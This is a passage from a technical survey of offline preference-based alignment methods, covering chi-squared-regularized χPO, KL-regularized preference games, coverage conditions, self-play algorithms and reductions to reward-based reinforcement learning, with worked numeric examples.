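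The implicit reward of a policy is β · φ(π(a)/π_ref(a)), where φ(z) = z + log z. The z comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the log z comes from a KL penalty that the method also keeps. The chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. The KL penalty prevents this, and any positive weight on it is enough in the reward-based analysis.

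Write g(a, b) for the difference between the new policy's implicit rewards for a and b, and g_t(a, b) for the same difference under the current policy. The regression makes

(1 + 1/s) · g(a, b) − (1/s) · g_t(a, b)

as close as possible to r_t(a) − r_t(b), where s sets the step size. With a perfect fit, this is a step of mirror descent with the mixed penalty in place of KL. Rearranging gives g = (s · (r_t(a) − r_t(b)) + g_t)/(1 + s), so each policy's implicit reward is a weighted sum of the rewards from earlier rounds, with weights that add up to less than 1.

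After the last round, the algorithm outputs a uniform mixture of all T policies, which answers by picking one of them at random. The algorithm needs the mixture because its guarantee applies to the average over the rounds, not to the last policy.

### The cap on density ratios

The density ratios stay bounded because the implicit rewards do. If the rewards span a range R, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference policy. Under a KL penalty of the same weight, the limit is e^(R/β).

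Suppose the reference gives some response once in a million times, and the preference model wrongly predicts that it always beats every other response. Its estimated margin against a typical response is 1, while typical responses have a margin of about 0 against each other, so R is 1. At β = 0.05, the cap is 1 + 1/0.05 = 21. The policy that maximizes the estimated margin minus the mixed penalty gives the response about 18 times in a million. With the KL penalty alone, the policy would give it 99.8% of the time.

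Margins can differ by up to 2, so the cap in a preference game can be as high as 1 + 2/β, or 41 here. Either way, the learner can't put much probability on a response that the data barely contain. This also rules out the behavior Gupta and colleagues object to, where a pessimistic learner gives an unseen response half the time as a precaution.

### The guarantee

Theorem 7.2 bounds the duality gap in the game without KL terms. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the gap is at most the smallest value, over all C ≥ 1, of

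miss(C) + C · (V · log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π| · |𝓛|/δ)/√n).

Here |Π| and |𝓛| are the numbers of candidate policies and margin functions, and V bounds the quantity that the regression fits. The theorem sets T = mn/(nV² + m), β = 1/√T and s = 1/T.

The first term, miss(C), comes from restricting the opponent. It is the difference between the margin of the learned policy's strongest opponent and that of the strongest opponent whose chi-squared divergence from π_ref is at most C on every prompt. The second term is the statistical error multiplied by C. Increasing C shrinks the first term and raises the second. The bound holds for all values of C at once, so the algorithm does not need to set C.

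The second term alone bounds, up to a constant, the margin by which any opponent in the ball can beat the learned policy. Gupta and colleagues prove a similar bound for their covered policies, but their learner has to fix the size of the covered set before training.

The proof uses the earlier change-of-measure argument. In each round, the error on a matchup between π_t and an opponent in the ball is at most √(A(π_t) · A(opponent)) · ε. The penalty cancels the part that grows with A(π_t), as it did for rewards, but the opponent's part remains, so the bound still depends on C.

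### Covering a good enough reply

Huang and colleagues describe the resulting condition as requiring the data to cover an approximate best response to each policy the learner might output. Suppose the reference policy gives W 50% of the time, X 30%, Y almost 20%, and gibberish one time in a million. W is the von Neumann winner, and the gibberish loses to everything else.

Unilateral coverage is very poor here because it requires the data to compare W with the gibberish, which makes the coefficient 1/(0.5 × 0.000001), or 2 million. But the gibberish is never the best reply, and a ball of radius 2 contains the policies that always answer W, X or Y, so miss(2) is 0 whatever the learner outputs.

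Suppose Z, a polished version of Y, replaces the gibberish. If Y beats the learned policy 78% of the time and Z beats it 80% of the time, their margins are 0.56 and 0.6, and miss(2) is at most 0.04. A ball that includes the policy that always answers Z would need a radius of about 500,000, so it is much better to accept the 0.04.

The condition fails when a rare response is the only strong reply. In the two-world example, a and b tie and the data never contain c. In world 1, c is the best reply to a policy that always answers b, with a margin of 1. No reply in the data has a margin above 0, so miss(C) is 1 for every C. If its estimates for a and b were accurate, Iterative χPO would stay at the even mixture of a and b, which has a gap of 0.5 in both worlds, consistent with the impossibility theorem.

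Unilateral coverage depends on how often responses appear in the data, while this condition also depends on which responses win. That makes it easier to satisfy but harder to check, because a developer would need to know how well the missing responses do against the learned policy.

The theorem also implies a bound in terms of unilateral coverage, because every policy's chi-squared divergence is at most C_uni. For example, suppose four responses have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, and the winner always gives the first response. Then C_uni is 200, but a chi-squared ball of radius 49.5 contains every policy.

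However, the error grows in proportion to C, whereas PELHF's grows with the square root of its coverage coefficient. Both errors shrink like 1/√n, so the data needed for a given accuracy scale with 49.5², or about 2,450, compared with at most 200 for PELHF. (The paper's discussion describes the requirement as proportional to C, but the stated bound gives C².) *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) obtains a faster 1/n rate for general preferences under a different coverage condition.

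### What the theorem assumes

Iterative χPO is much easier to compute than PELHF because every step is an ordinary regression, but it needs stronger assumptions about the policies. Both methods assume realizability, but iterative χPO also needs the policy class to contain the exact result of every update from any policy in the class with any candidate margin function. A neural network is unlikely to satisfy this exactly.

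The number of rounds is another obstacle. With 10,000 labels, 40,000 unlabeled pairs, and V at its smallest permitted value of 2, the theorem sets T to 5,000. The developer would have to train 5,000 language models in sequence and keep them all for the final mixture.

V is unlikely to be that small. The regression multiplies differences between two policies by 1/s, which equals T, and V must bound the result for every pair of policies in the class. If the implicit rewards of two policies differ by 0.1 on some pair of responses, V must be at least about T/10. With 5,000 rounds, V is at least about 500, which raises the number of unlabeled pairs needed to keep T at 5,000 from 40,000 to 2.5 billion. Unlabeled pairs are easy to collect, but 2.5 billion is too many to be practical. A practical version would presumably use far fewer rounds and give up the guarantee.

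### Experiments with language models

Huang and colleagues tested only χPO, the reward-based version, which has no opponent and no rounds of self-play. It differs from DPO only in using β · (z + log z) as the implicit reward instead of β · log z, where z is the density ratio.

They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts from about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o then judged the model's summaries against those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives average win rates over three runs, with standard errors:

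| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With a weak penalty, DPO collapses but χPO doesn't. With the standard settings in the first row, the two perform about equally. A given β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so the fairest comparison is between each method's best result, and those differ only within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings, which matters to a developer who can't collect new labels to check the result.

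The experiment is also a loose test of the chi-squared theory. The density ratios made training unstable, so the researchers replaced z with a power of z and chose the power and the KL weight by a small grid search. In five of the six settings they used z^(1/4), which corresponds to a penalty between KL and chi-squared. Only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used chi-squared itself. The researchers say the weaker penalties have similar guarantees with slower rates, but they don't write out the proof.

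Later work has extended the approach more in theory than in experiments. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts it to corrupted labels and to labels randomized for privacy, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses a chi-squared penalty to prove a single-policy guarantee for a reward-based method. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) finds that the self-play method SPPO is closely related to chi-squared-regularized imitation learning. Nobody appears to have run Iterative χPO itself on a language model.

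The nearest experiment is less encouraging. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, added various penalties to SPPO and trained Mistral-7B with a small general preference model as the judge. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following, with a correction for answer length. After three rounds the results were:

| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| none | 28.5% |
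| chi-squared | 30.0% |
| KL | 34.2% |
| KL in both directions | 35.4% |

Chi-squared helped a little, but KL helped much more. Both penalties also made the model's responses more diverse. Tang and colleagues note that diversity rose more slowly with chi-squared, which they regard as the stronger regularizer.

Their setting differs from the offline problem because the model generated new responses in every round and the judge compared them, so the learner never depended on a fixed set of comparisons. The judge could still be wrong about unfamiliar responses, and SPPO without a penalty did get worse in later rounds. But the researchers estimated each penalty from only five responses per prompt. Chi-squared can depend mostly on rare responses with very high density ratios, and a sample of five will usually miss them.

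## The case that KL regularization replaces explicit pessimism

Huang and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty because it can grow more slowly than the errors it has to offset. Zhang and colleagues leave the penalty unchanged and use no adversary, version space or error bars. They prove that the plug-in method's duality gap in a KL-regularized game shrinks like 1/n, while the bound for PELHF shrinks like 1/√n. The data must still have unilateral coverage.

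### The lucky label again

The method has two steps. The first codes each label as y = 1 if people preferred a to b and y = −1 otherwise, and picks the candidate margin function g that minimizes the sum of (g(a, b) − y)² over the records. The second computes the equilibrium of the KL-regularized game with the fitted function ĝ in place of the true margin ℓ. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the duality gap is at most

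(η + η³) · C_uni · log(|𝒢|/δ) / n,

where |𝒢| is the number of candidates and C_uni is the unilateral coefficient based on the D² divergence.

The S/T/U example shows how the KL terms help. Its only label comparing T with U favors T, although people prefer U 80% of the time. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. The last column shows how often the strongest opponent wins in the true game if it can ignore the KL terms.

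| Policy | S | T | U | Strongest opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equilibrium of the estimated game, no KL terms | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| equilibrium of the estimated game, η = 1 | 35% | 43% | 22% | 61% |
| equilibrium of the true game, η = 1 | 35% | 27% | 38% | 56% |

The wrong label still makes the policy answer T too often, but the penalty stops it from answering T every time. The middle policy's duality gap is 0.17 in the game with KL terms, while always answering T has a gap of 1.2 in the game without them.

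### Why errors count only when squared

The faster rate comes from two properties of KL-regularized games. The first concerns a player who doesn't give the best response. If the opponent plays π′ and the best response is π†, a player who uses π instead loses

J(π†, π′) − J(π, π′) = (1/η) KL(π‖π†).

Near the best response, this loss is roughly proportional to the square of the deviation. Suppose there are two responses and π† gives each half the time. At η = 1, a policy that gives the first one 60% of the time loses 0.020, and one that gives it 55% of the time loses 0.005. Without KL terms the payoff is linear, so halving the deviation would only halve the loss.

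The second property is that a softmax policy changes smoothly with the margins that define it. If two softmax policies have the same reference and their margins differ by at most ε for every response, the KL divergence between them is at most η²ε²/2. A player who acts on margins that are off by at most ε therefore loses at most ηε²/2 in payoff. At η = 1, an error of 0.1 lowers the payoff by at most 0.005. In a game without KL terms, the same error could lower it by 0.2, if the learner overrates one response by 0.1 and underrates a better one by 0.1.

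These two properties already bound the plug-in policy π̂, which is the best response to itself in the estimated game. Its shortfall in the true game is therefore at most

(η/2) · (the largest error in any response's margin against π̂)².

For a least-squares fit, the average squared error on the data shrinks like 1/n, so this would give the faster rate if the data covered π̂ well. But π̂ depends on the data and may favor responses that the data barely contain. PELHF's proof uses pessimism to avoid that problem, but the error in its bound is not squared.

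### How skew symmetry removes the learned policy

Zhang and colleagues show that π̂ can't be far from the true equilibrium π\* unless the estimates are wrong about π\* itself. In a preference game, the argument takes a few lines. Let e(a, b) = ĝ(a, b) − ℓ(a, b) be the estimation error and δ(a) = π̂(a) − π\*(a) the difference between the two policies. Both policies have a softmax formula, so taking logarithms and subtracting gives

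log(π̂(a)/π\*(a)) = η · [ĝ(a, π̂) − ℓ(a, π\*)] + a constant.

Now multiply both sides by δ(a) and add over all responses. The constant drops out because the differences δ(a) add up to 0, which leaves

KL(π̂‖π\*) + KL(π\*‖π̂) = η · the sum of δ(a) · [ĝ(a, π̂) − ℓ(a, π\*)].

The bracket is the sum of three parts:

- ℓ(a, δ), the true effect of the opponent's change from π\* to π̂;
- e(a, δ), the error in estimating that effect;
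- e(a, π\*), the error in a's margin against the equilibrium policy.

The second part is the difficult one because it depends on how well the data cover the learned policy. Multiplying it by δ(a) and summing over a gives the sum of δ(a) · δ(b) · e(a, b) over all pairs. Each pair appears in both orders, and e changes sign when a and b are swapped, so the sum is 0 however large the individual errors are. The first part vanishes in the same way.

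Only e(a, π\*) remains. Call its largest absolute value over all responses the unilateral error, E, and let d be the sum of |δ(a)|. The right-hand side is then at most η · d · E. The left-hand side is at least d² by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence. So d is at most ηE. Zhang and colleagues add the distances for both players, which gives a bound of 2ηE. In the S/T/U example at η = 1, E is 0.61 and the actual distance d is 0.33.

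Their proof also covers zero-sum games whose payoffs aren't skew-symmetric, such as the two small games in Cui and Du's counterexample. It puts both players' payoffs into one larger matrix, which is skew-symmetric because one player's gain is the other's loss.

To get from distance to the duality gap, Zhang and colleagues split the strongest opponent's advantage over π̂ into two parts:

| Part | Equals 1/η times | The margins behind the two policies differ by at most |
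|---|---|---|
| what the strongest opponent gains beyond what π\* would gain | KL(π\*‖the best response to π̂) | d |
| what π\* gains against π̂ | KL(π̂‖π\*) | d + E |

Since d is at most a multiple of ηE, both parts are at most multiples of E². Zhang and colleagues conclude that one player's shortfall is at most (2η + 10η³) times the average of E² over prompts. The duality gap is the sum of both players' shortfalls, so it is at most twice that. Unilateral coverage then bounds the average of E² by C_uni times the average squared error on the data.

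The constants in the bound are loose. In the S/T/U example, the bound on one player's shortfall is 4.5, while the actual shortfall is 0.085. The proof is valuable for its rate and because it doesn't need to assume that the data cover the learned policy.

### What the data still have to cover

Dropping pessimism removes a computation from the algorithm but keeps the coverage assumption. Zhang and colleagues assume unilateral coverage, as Ye and colleagues do, and their bound is infinite without it.

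The two-world example shows that KL terms can't make up for missing comparisons. In that example, a and b tie, the data never contain c, and the comparisons with c determine whether a or b is the winner. If the reference policy is uniform over the three responses and η = 1, the equilibrium in world 1 gives a, b and c about 41%, 24% and 35% of the time, and the figures for a and b are swapped in world 2. Both worlds fit the data equally well. A learner that solves the wrong one has a duality gap of 0.19, which more data of the same kind won't reduce.

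The KL terms can even make unilateral coverage harder to satisfy, because they change which policy is the equilibrium. In the S/T/U example without KL terms, always answering S is a von Neumann winner, so one comparison between T and U was enough for excellent coverage (C_uni of about 2). With KL terms, a uniform reference and η = 1, the equilibrium policy gives all three responses, so the data also have to cover T against U. If any preferences are possible, C_uni rises to about 7,600. PELHF's guarantee has the same problem when the game has KL terms.

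In every KL-regularized game, the equilibrium gives each response at least e^(−2η) times its probability under the reference policy, so it can't avoid any response that the reference might give. When the penalty is strong, unilateral coverage requires data comparing the reference policy's typical responses with everything else an opponent might say. A good preference model can reduce the number of comparisons needed by generalizing from some pairs to others, and the D² divergence accounts for this.

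### Self-play on the estimated game

Solving the game exactly is impractical for a language model, so Zhang and colleagues also analyze self-play. The learner fits ĝ once, then runs mirror descent on the estimated game without collecting new labels. It uses the same decreasing step sizes as when P is known and outputs the last policy.

After T rounds, the total distance between the last policies and the estimated equilibrium, added over both players, is at most 8η/√(T + 1). The proof then has to show that a small distance means a small change in the duality gap. This isn't obvious, since KL divergence can change very steeply when a probability is close to 0. But every policy that self-play produces stays within a factor of e^(2η) of the reference, which limits the steepness. Within that range, changing the policies by some total distance changes the gap by at most three times as much. The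 gap of the last policy is therefore at most

24η/√(T + 1) + the bound for the exact equilibrium.

At η = 1, the first term, the optimization error, falls to 0.1 after about 57,600 rounds. Halving it takes four times as many rounds, while doubling the data halves the statistical error in the second term, so the number of rounds must grow like n² for the guarantee to keep its 1/n rate. The real requirement is probably milder, because the proof adds the two errors and doesn't use the fact that losses are quadratic near the equilibrium.

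### Covering the reference policy instead

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* had already reached the 1/n rate for general preferences in October 2025. "Greedy" here means using the estimated preferences without adjusting them to be more pessimistic or optimistic. Its offline method is again the plug-in method, with maximum likelihood in place of least squares.

The paper describes its requirement as single-policy coverage, which sounds as if it contradicts the impossibility theorem for data that cover only the winner. But the single policy is the reference, π_ref, and the equilibrium doesn't appear in the condition at all. The coefficient is

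C_ref = max over prompts and pairs a, b of π_ref(a) π_ref(b) / (μ₁(a) μ₂(b)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions of the first and second responses in the data. If both responses come from the reference policy, C_ref is 1. (The paper defines μ₁ and μ₂ as the frequencies observed in the dataset. Taken literally, this would make C_ref infinite whenever the reference could give a response that happens not to appear. The proof treats them as the distributions from which the responses were drawn.)

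The two-world example creates no contradiction, whether or not the reference policy can produce c. If it can, C_ref is infinite because the data never contain c. If it can't, neither player can use c.

Covering the reference is enough because no relevant policy can stray far from it. In this paper the payoff is P, which lies between 0 and 1, so any equilibrium or best response gives each response at most e^η times as often as the reference. If the estimates are accurate on pairs of responses from the reference, they are also fairly accurate on every contest that matters in the game. The price is an exponential factor. To bring one player's shortfall down to ε, the theorem asks for

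8η · (e^(2η) + 4η² e^(8η)) · C_ref · log(|𝒫|/δ) / ε

records. The factor in front of C_ref is about 95,000 at η = 1 and 2.3 billion at η = 2, which corresponds to η = 1 in the game with margins. The paper lists the need for such exponential factors as a question for further work.

Zhang and colleagues' bound has only η + η³ where the greedy bound has an exponential factor, but it isn't better in every case. Their C_uni can be enormous when the reference model rarely gives some response. If the data come from the reference model, any preferences are possible, and the model gives a particular response one time in a billion, then C_uni is at least about half a billion, because an opponent might always give that response. C_ref is still 1. When the KL penalty is strong, such an opponent would incur a large penalty, which is reflected in the greedy bound but not in C_uni. As the penalty weakens,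 the exponential factor in the greedy bound soon exceeds C_uni.

The paper's experiments all concern online learning, where the learner can request new labels. In each round, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference, then refits the preferences and solves the game again. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T, compared with the √T implied by earlier work. Online learners usually have to seek out uncertain responses deliberately, but here the softmax policy does some of this automatically because it keeps a positive probability on every response the reference can give.

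In simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling learned about as fast as methods that favor uncertain responses, but its total shortfall was slightly higher. None of the experiments were offline or used language models.

### More than two players

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (May 2026) extends the approach to m players whose interests may partly coincide. This setting could describe several agents, each with its own reward and reference policy. The method, GANE, fits each player's reward by least squares and computes a Nash equilibrium of the resulting KL-regularized game.

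Skew symmetry no longer helps, since one player's gain need not be another's loss. The proof instead uses the shorter argument above, which bounds each player's shortfall by the squared error against the learned policies. The learner may misjudge both what its current policies earn and what a player would earn by deviating. To first order these errors cancel, because each learned policy is the best response to the others in the estimated game, so only squared errors remain. The cancellation requires the players to choose independently, and the paper attributes the fast rate to this independence rather than to opposed interests.

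The proof still has to deal with coverage of the learned policies. It does so in the same way as the greedy bound, by using the fact that they stay close to the reference. The data must cover every case in which one player deviates while the others follow their reference policies, and the total gap is then of order

m · η · C · e^(ηm) · log(|𝒬|/δ) / n,

where |𝒬| is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures that coverage. A developer knows the reference policy, so this condition is easier to check than one that refers to an unknown equilibrium. But at η = 1, the factor e^(ηm) is about 7 for two players and 22,000 for ten.

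Computing a Nash equilibrium is also believed to be intractable in large games of this kind. The paper therefore offers a second algorithm, GAMD, in which every player runs mirror descent against the others. It outputs the average of the joint policies over all rounds, which is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The players' choices are correlated in that average, so the two errors no longer cancel and the statistical error shrinks only like 1/√n. At least in this analysis, the fast rate holds only for the Nash equilibrium, which is hard to compute. A two-player preference game avoids this problem because self-play can find its Nash equilibrium.

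### Games with several turns

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers two players with opposed interests who act over H turns. For language models, this could be a long conversation or a task that requires several tool calls. The paper's method, ROSE, works backward from the last turn. It estimates that turn's payoffs, solves its game with KL terms, and uses the resulting value as part of the payoff of the turn before. A second version, SOS-MD, replaces the exact solution at each turn with self-play.

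Chen and colleagues describe KL regularization as implicit pessimism. The best response multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so an action the reference almost never takes should stay rare even if the learner badly overrates it. But this depends on the strength of the penalty. In Huang and colleagues' example, a KL-regularized policy gave a bad response 96% of the time, although the reference gave it only once in 2,000 times.

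The duality gap in their theorem is of order

(ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) · C_uni · log(|𝒬|/δ) / n.

For ten turns, H⁵ is 100,000 and H⁹ is a billion. But the theorem has a more serious limitation. It requires

η ≤ 1 / (4H² · (1 + log(1/α)/η)),

where α is the smallest positive probability that a reference policy gives to any action. Multiplying both sides by the expression in the inner brackets turns this into

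η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²).

The right-hand side is at most 0.25, even for a single turn, so α has to be at least 78%. If a reference policy gives positive probability to more than one action in some situation, at least one of those actions has a probability of 50% or less, and log(1/α) is at least 0.69. So the condition fails unless the reference policies always take the same action in a given situation. In that case the KL terms rule out any other action, so there is nothing to learn.

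As stated, the theorem therefore does not apply to any game of practical interest. The guarantee for SOS-MD has the same condition, but the single-turn theorem in *Beyond Pessimism* does not. The approach may still work with several turns, but it needs a proof under a weaker condition.

### The same rate with pessimism

It would be easy to conclude that pessimism was what slowed learning down. Reward-based learning suggests otherwise. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, reach the 1/n rate with a pessimistic method, and they need only single-policy coverage. The learner estimates the reward of each response, subtracts an error bar and outputs the softmax policy for the reduced rewards. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of records it needs for a shortfall of ε is

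η · D²(π\*) · log N / ε,

where π\* is now the best policy under the KL-regularized reward, D²(π\*) is the average D² divergence of its responses, and N measures the size of the class of reward functions. The data come from the reference policy.

Their proof and the greedy one start from the same inequality. If a learner uses the softmax policy for an estimated reward r̂ instead of the true reward r, its shortfall is at most

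η · the average of (r̂(a) − r(a))² over responses from π_mid.

Here π_mid is the softmax policy for some reward function between r and r̂. That reward function is unknown, so a learner without pessimism needs data that cover every policy between π\* and its own. With pessimism, all the errors are underestimates, so moving from π\* toward the learned policy takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest at π\*, and covering π\* is enough.

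Overrating a rare response can cause a much larger loss than underrating it by the same amount. Suppose all responses are equally good, and the reference policy gives one of them once in a million times. At η = 10, a learner that overrates that response by 1 gives it 2.2% of the time and falls 0.019 short of the optimal KL-regularized value. If the response is underrated by 1 instead, the learner practically never gives it, and the shortfall is 0.0000001.

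Pessimism is thus still useful with KL terms. The greedy paper also has a reward-based theorem that needs no pessimism, but its bound contains a factor of e^(2η + 1) even when the data come from the reference policy. At η = 5 this factor is about 60,000, while the density ratio of the best policy is at most e^η, or about 148, and may be far lower if that policy stays close to the reference. The comparison is only approximate, because Zhao and colleagues state their upper bound in terms of D², which can be larger or smaller than the density ratio.

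They also prove that no algorithm can avoid needing more data when coverage is poor. For any ratio C between 2 and e^(η/4), there are problems in which the best policy's density ratio is at most C and every algorithm needs on the order of η · C · log N / ε records once ε is small. Coverage therefore multiplies the number of records needed, rather than adding a fixed number that matters less as the learner aims for greater accuracy.

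Zhao and colleagues show that with a chi-squared penalty in place of KL, the plug-in method reaches the 1/n rate without pessimism and without any coverage coefficient, as long as the objective they use to judge the result also includes the penalty. This penalty keeps both the best policy and the learned one close to the data.

Their simulations are consistent with this. In problems with two possible actions, the shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n under both penalties. Worse coverage increased it under KL but made no difference under chi-squared. A test on images of handwritten digits gave similar results, although the effect of coverage under KL weakened as the dataset grew.

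The fast rate therefore comes from the curvature that the KL terms give to the objective, and it is compatible with pessimism. PELHF's 1/√n rate may reflect Ye and colleagues' analysis more than how well the algorithm learns. However, Zhao and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly, because for comparison data they assume Bradley–Terry preferences, which give each response a reward that doesn't depend on an opponent. In a preference game, a pessimistic estimate also changes which opponent looks strongest, and underestimating one response's margin over another means overestimating the second response's margin over the first.

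## The case for reducing the game to reward-based learning

If algorithms that learn from rewards can already solve preference games, general preferences may need few new methods. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, argue that they mostly can. They study an agent that takes H actions in a row, each of which affects the situation it faces next. People compare pairs of complete runs instead of giving the agent rewards. The agent learns online, so it can always make another run and ask for another comparison rather than rely on a fixed dataset.

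### Turning comparisons into rewards

Suppose first that a reward does exist. People prefer one run to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two runs. The learner knows σ but not the rewards. Wang and colleagues place a *preference-to-reward interface* between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It picks one run as a yardstick and keeps a list of all reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. Whenever the algorithm asks for the reward of a new run, the interface does one of two things:

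- If the listed functions nearly agree on how much better the run is than the yardstick, it returns that difference as the reward.
- If they disagree, it asks people to compare the run with the yardstick many times, converts the win rate into a reward difference, and removes the functions that don't fit.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a win rate of 73% becomes a reward of 1.

The algorithm needs no more runs than it would with true rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in them. It needs on the order of d²/(κ²g²) comparisons, ignoring logarithms. Here g is the error the algorithm tolerates, κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences, and d is the *eluder dimension* of the reward functions, which is roughly the number of mistakes a learner can make in the worst case before it identifies the right function.

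Wang and colleagues emphasize that people's workload depends on how hard the reward is to learn and not on how many runs the algorithm makes, but the workload can still be heavy. When people compare single actions in an environment with M states, K actions and H steps, the bounds for coming within ε of the best policy are H³MK/ε² runs and H²M²K²/(κ²ε²) comparisons. The bound on comparisons is larger by a factor of MK/(Hκ²), which is 10,000 for 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and κ = 0.1. When people compare whole runs, κ can also be tiny. If total rewards can differ by 10, the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, κ, is about 0.000045, so 1/κ² is nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a less strict condition on the slope would be enough.

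Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose people always prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. One action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 3 with equal probability, and another always leads to outcome 2. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these preferences and make the second action better, but rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit equally well and make the first better. Comparisons between the outcomes can't determine which action is better, because they depend only on the order of the rewards and not on the distances between them.

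The preference game avoids this problem by requiring less. The gamble beats the safe action exactly half the time, so both are von Neumann winners, whatever the rewards are.

### When no reward fits

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues turn the problem into a Markov game. They give each player an independent copy of the agent's environment, which the other player cannot affect or observe. At the end, the first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its run to the second player's. An equilibrium under these restrictions is a pair of von Neumann winners for the original problem.

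The restriction on what players observe is essential because a player who could watch the opponent would learn to react to it, and the resulting policy would be useless to an agent acting alone. The construction changes nothing for a language model that gives a single response, because the Markov game is then just the preference game. The reduction is useful for longer tasks, where it allows the use of existing algorithms for games.

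The simplest case is when people judge only the final state, as when they inspect a kitchen that a robot has cleaned. Each player can then treat the game as an *adversarial Markov decision process*, an environment that always responds to actions in the same way but whose rewards an adversary may change after every run. *No-regret* algorithms exist for this problem. Regret is the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight and what the learner earned, and a no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per run shrink to zero.

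Both players run such an algorithm. After each round, a person compares the two final states, and the preferred player gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. If regret over k rounds is at most βk^(1−c), then (4β/ε)^(1/c) rounds are enough for a duality gap of ε. The cost depends heavily on the algorithm:

| Environment | Rounds needed, ignoring logarithms | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| M states and K actions | M²KH³/ε² | 4 times as many |
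| linear in d known features | d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ | 128 times as many |

Reducing the game to reward-based learning requires final-state preferences because reward-based algorithms need a reward that depends on the current state and action. With these preferences, a player's chance of winning against a given opponent is a function of its own final state. If people care about the whole run, that chance depends on everything the player did along the way.

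For that case, Wang and colleagues adapt *optimistic maximum likelihood estimation*. The learner keeps every model of the environment and every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and uses the most favorable of them to decide what to try next. The number of runs grows like 1/ε² times the eluder-type dimensions of the two classes and the logarithms of their sizes. PELHF keeps a similar set of plausible preference functions but uses the least favorable one, because an offline learner can't correct an overrated policy by trying it and collecting new data, as an online learner can.

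Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than learning from rewards. But without an underlying reward, their methods still need two players or an adversary. Wang and colleagues leave open whether finding a von Neumann winner can be reduced to an ordinary single-player reinforcement learning problem.

### One policy playing itself

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came close to such a reduction. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), trains one policy. In each round, the reward of a response is its average margin against the policy's own responses:

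r_t(a) = ℓ(a, π_t).

The policy then takes a small reinforcement learning step toward responses with high rewards. Each step is an ordinary single-player problem, although the reward changes each round.

One policy is enough because two players who run the same no-regret algorithm from the same starting policy π will always have the same policy. The first player's reward for response a is ℓ(a, π). The second player tries to lower the first player's margin, so its reward for a is −ℓ(π, a), which equals ℓ(a, π) because ℓ changes sign when its arguments are swapped. Both players therefore make the same update and arrive at the same new policy, and the argument repeats in every later round.

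For a single prompt with N possible responses, SPO can use the update

π_{t+1}(a) = π_t(a) · exp(α · ℓ(a, π_t)) / Z_t,

where α is the step size and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is self-play by mirror descent without the pull toward the reference policy. A short calculation shows why the average policy π̄ over T rounds is hard to beat. Starting from equal probabilities and multiplying the updates together gives

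π_{T+1}(a) = (1/N) · exp(α · T · ℓ(a, π̄)) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

A policy's average margin against itself is 0 and no margin exceeds 1 in size, so a standard inequality limits each Z_t to at most exp(α²/2). The left-hand side is a probability and can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives, for every response a,

ℓ(a, π̄) ≤ (log N)/(αT) + α/2.

In other words, if a response did well against the average policy, its probability would have grown until it dominated the latest policy. With the best choice of α, the right-hand side is √(2 log N / T). For three responses and 1,000 rounds this is 0.047, so no opponent can beat the average policy more than 52.4% of the time.

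Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate of order 1/T when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin. But the bound is proportional to the number of policies, so it is of little use for a language model.

### Two updates in the A/B/C game

In the A/B/C cycle, people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 80%. Suppose SPO starts with a probability of one third on each response and uses a step size of 1. The margins against this policy are −0.067 for A, −0.067 for B and 0.133 for C. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its margin and rescaling gives 31% for A, 31% for B and 38% for C.

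Now that C is more common, the margins for A, B and C change to −0.103, −0.048 and 0.124. B's margin improves because B beats C, while A's gets worse because A loses to C. The second update gives 28%, 29% and 43%.

Continuing in this way produces the following policies. The last two columns give the win rate of the strongest opponent against the latest policy and against the average of all policies so far.

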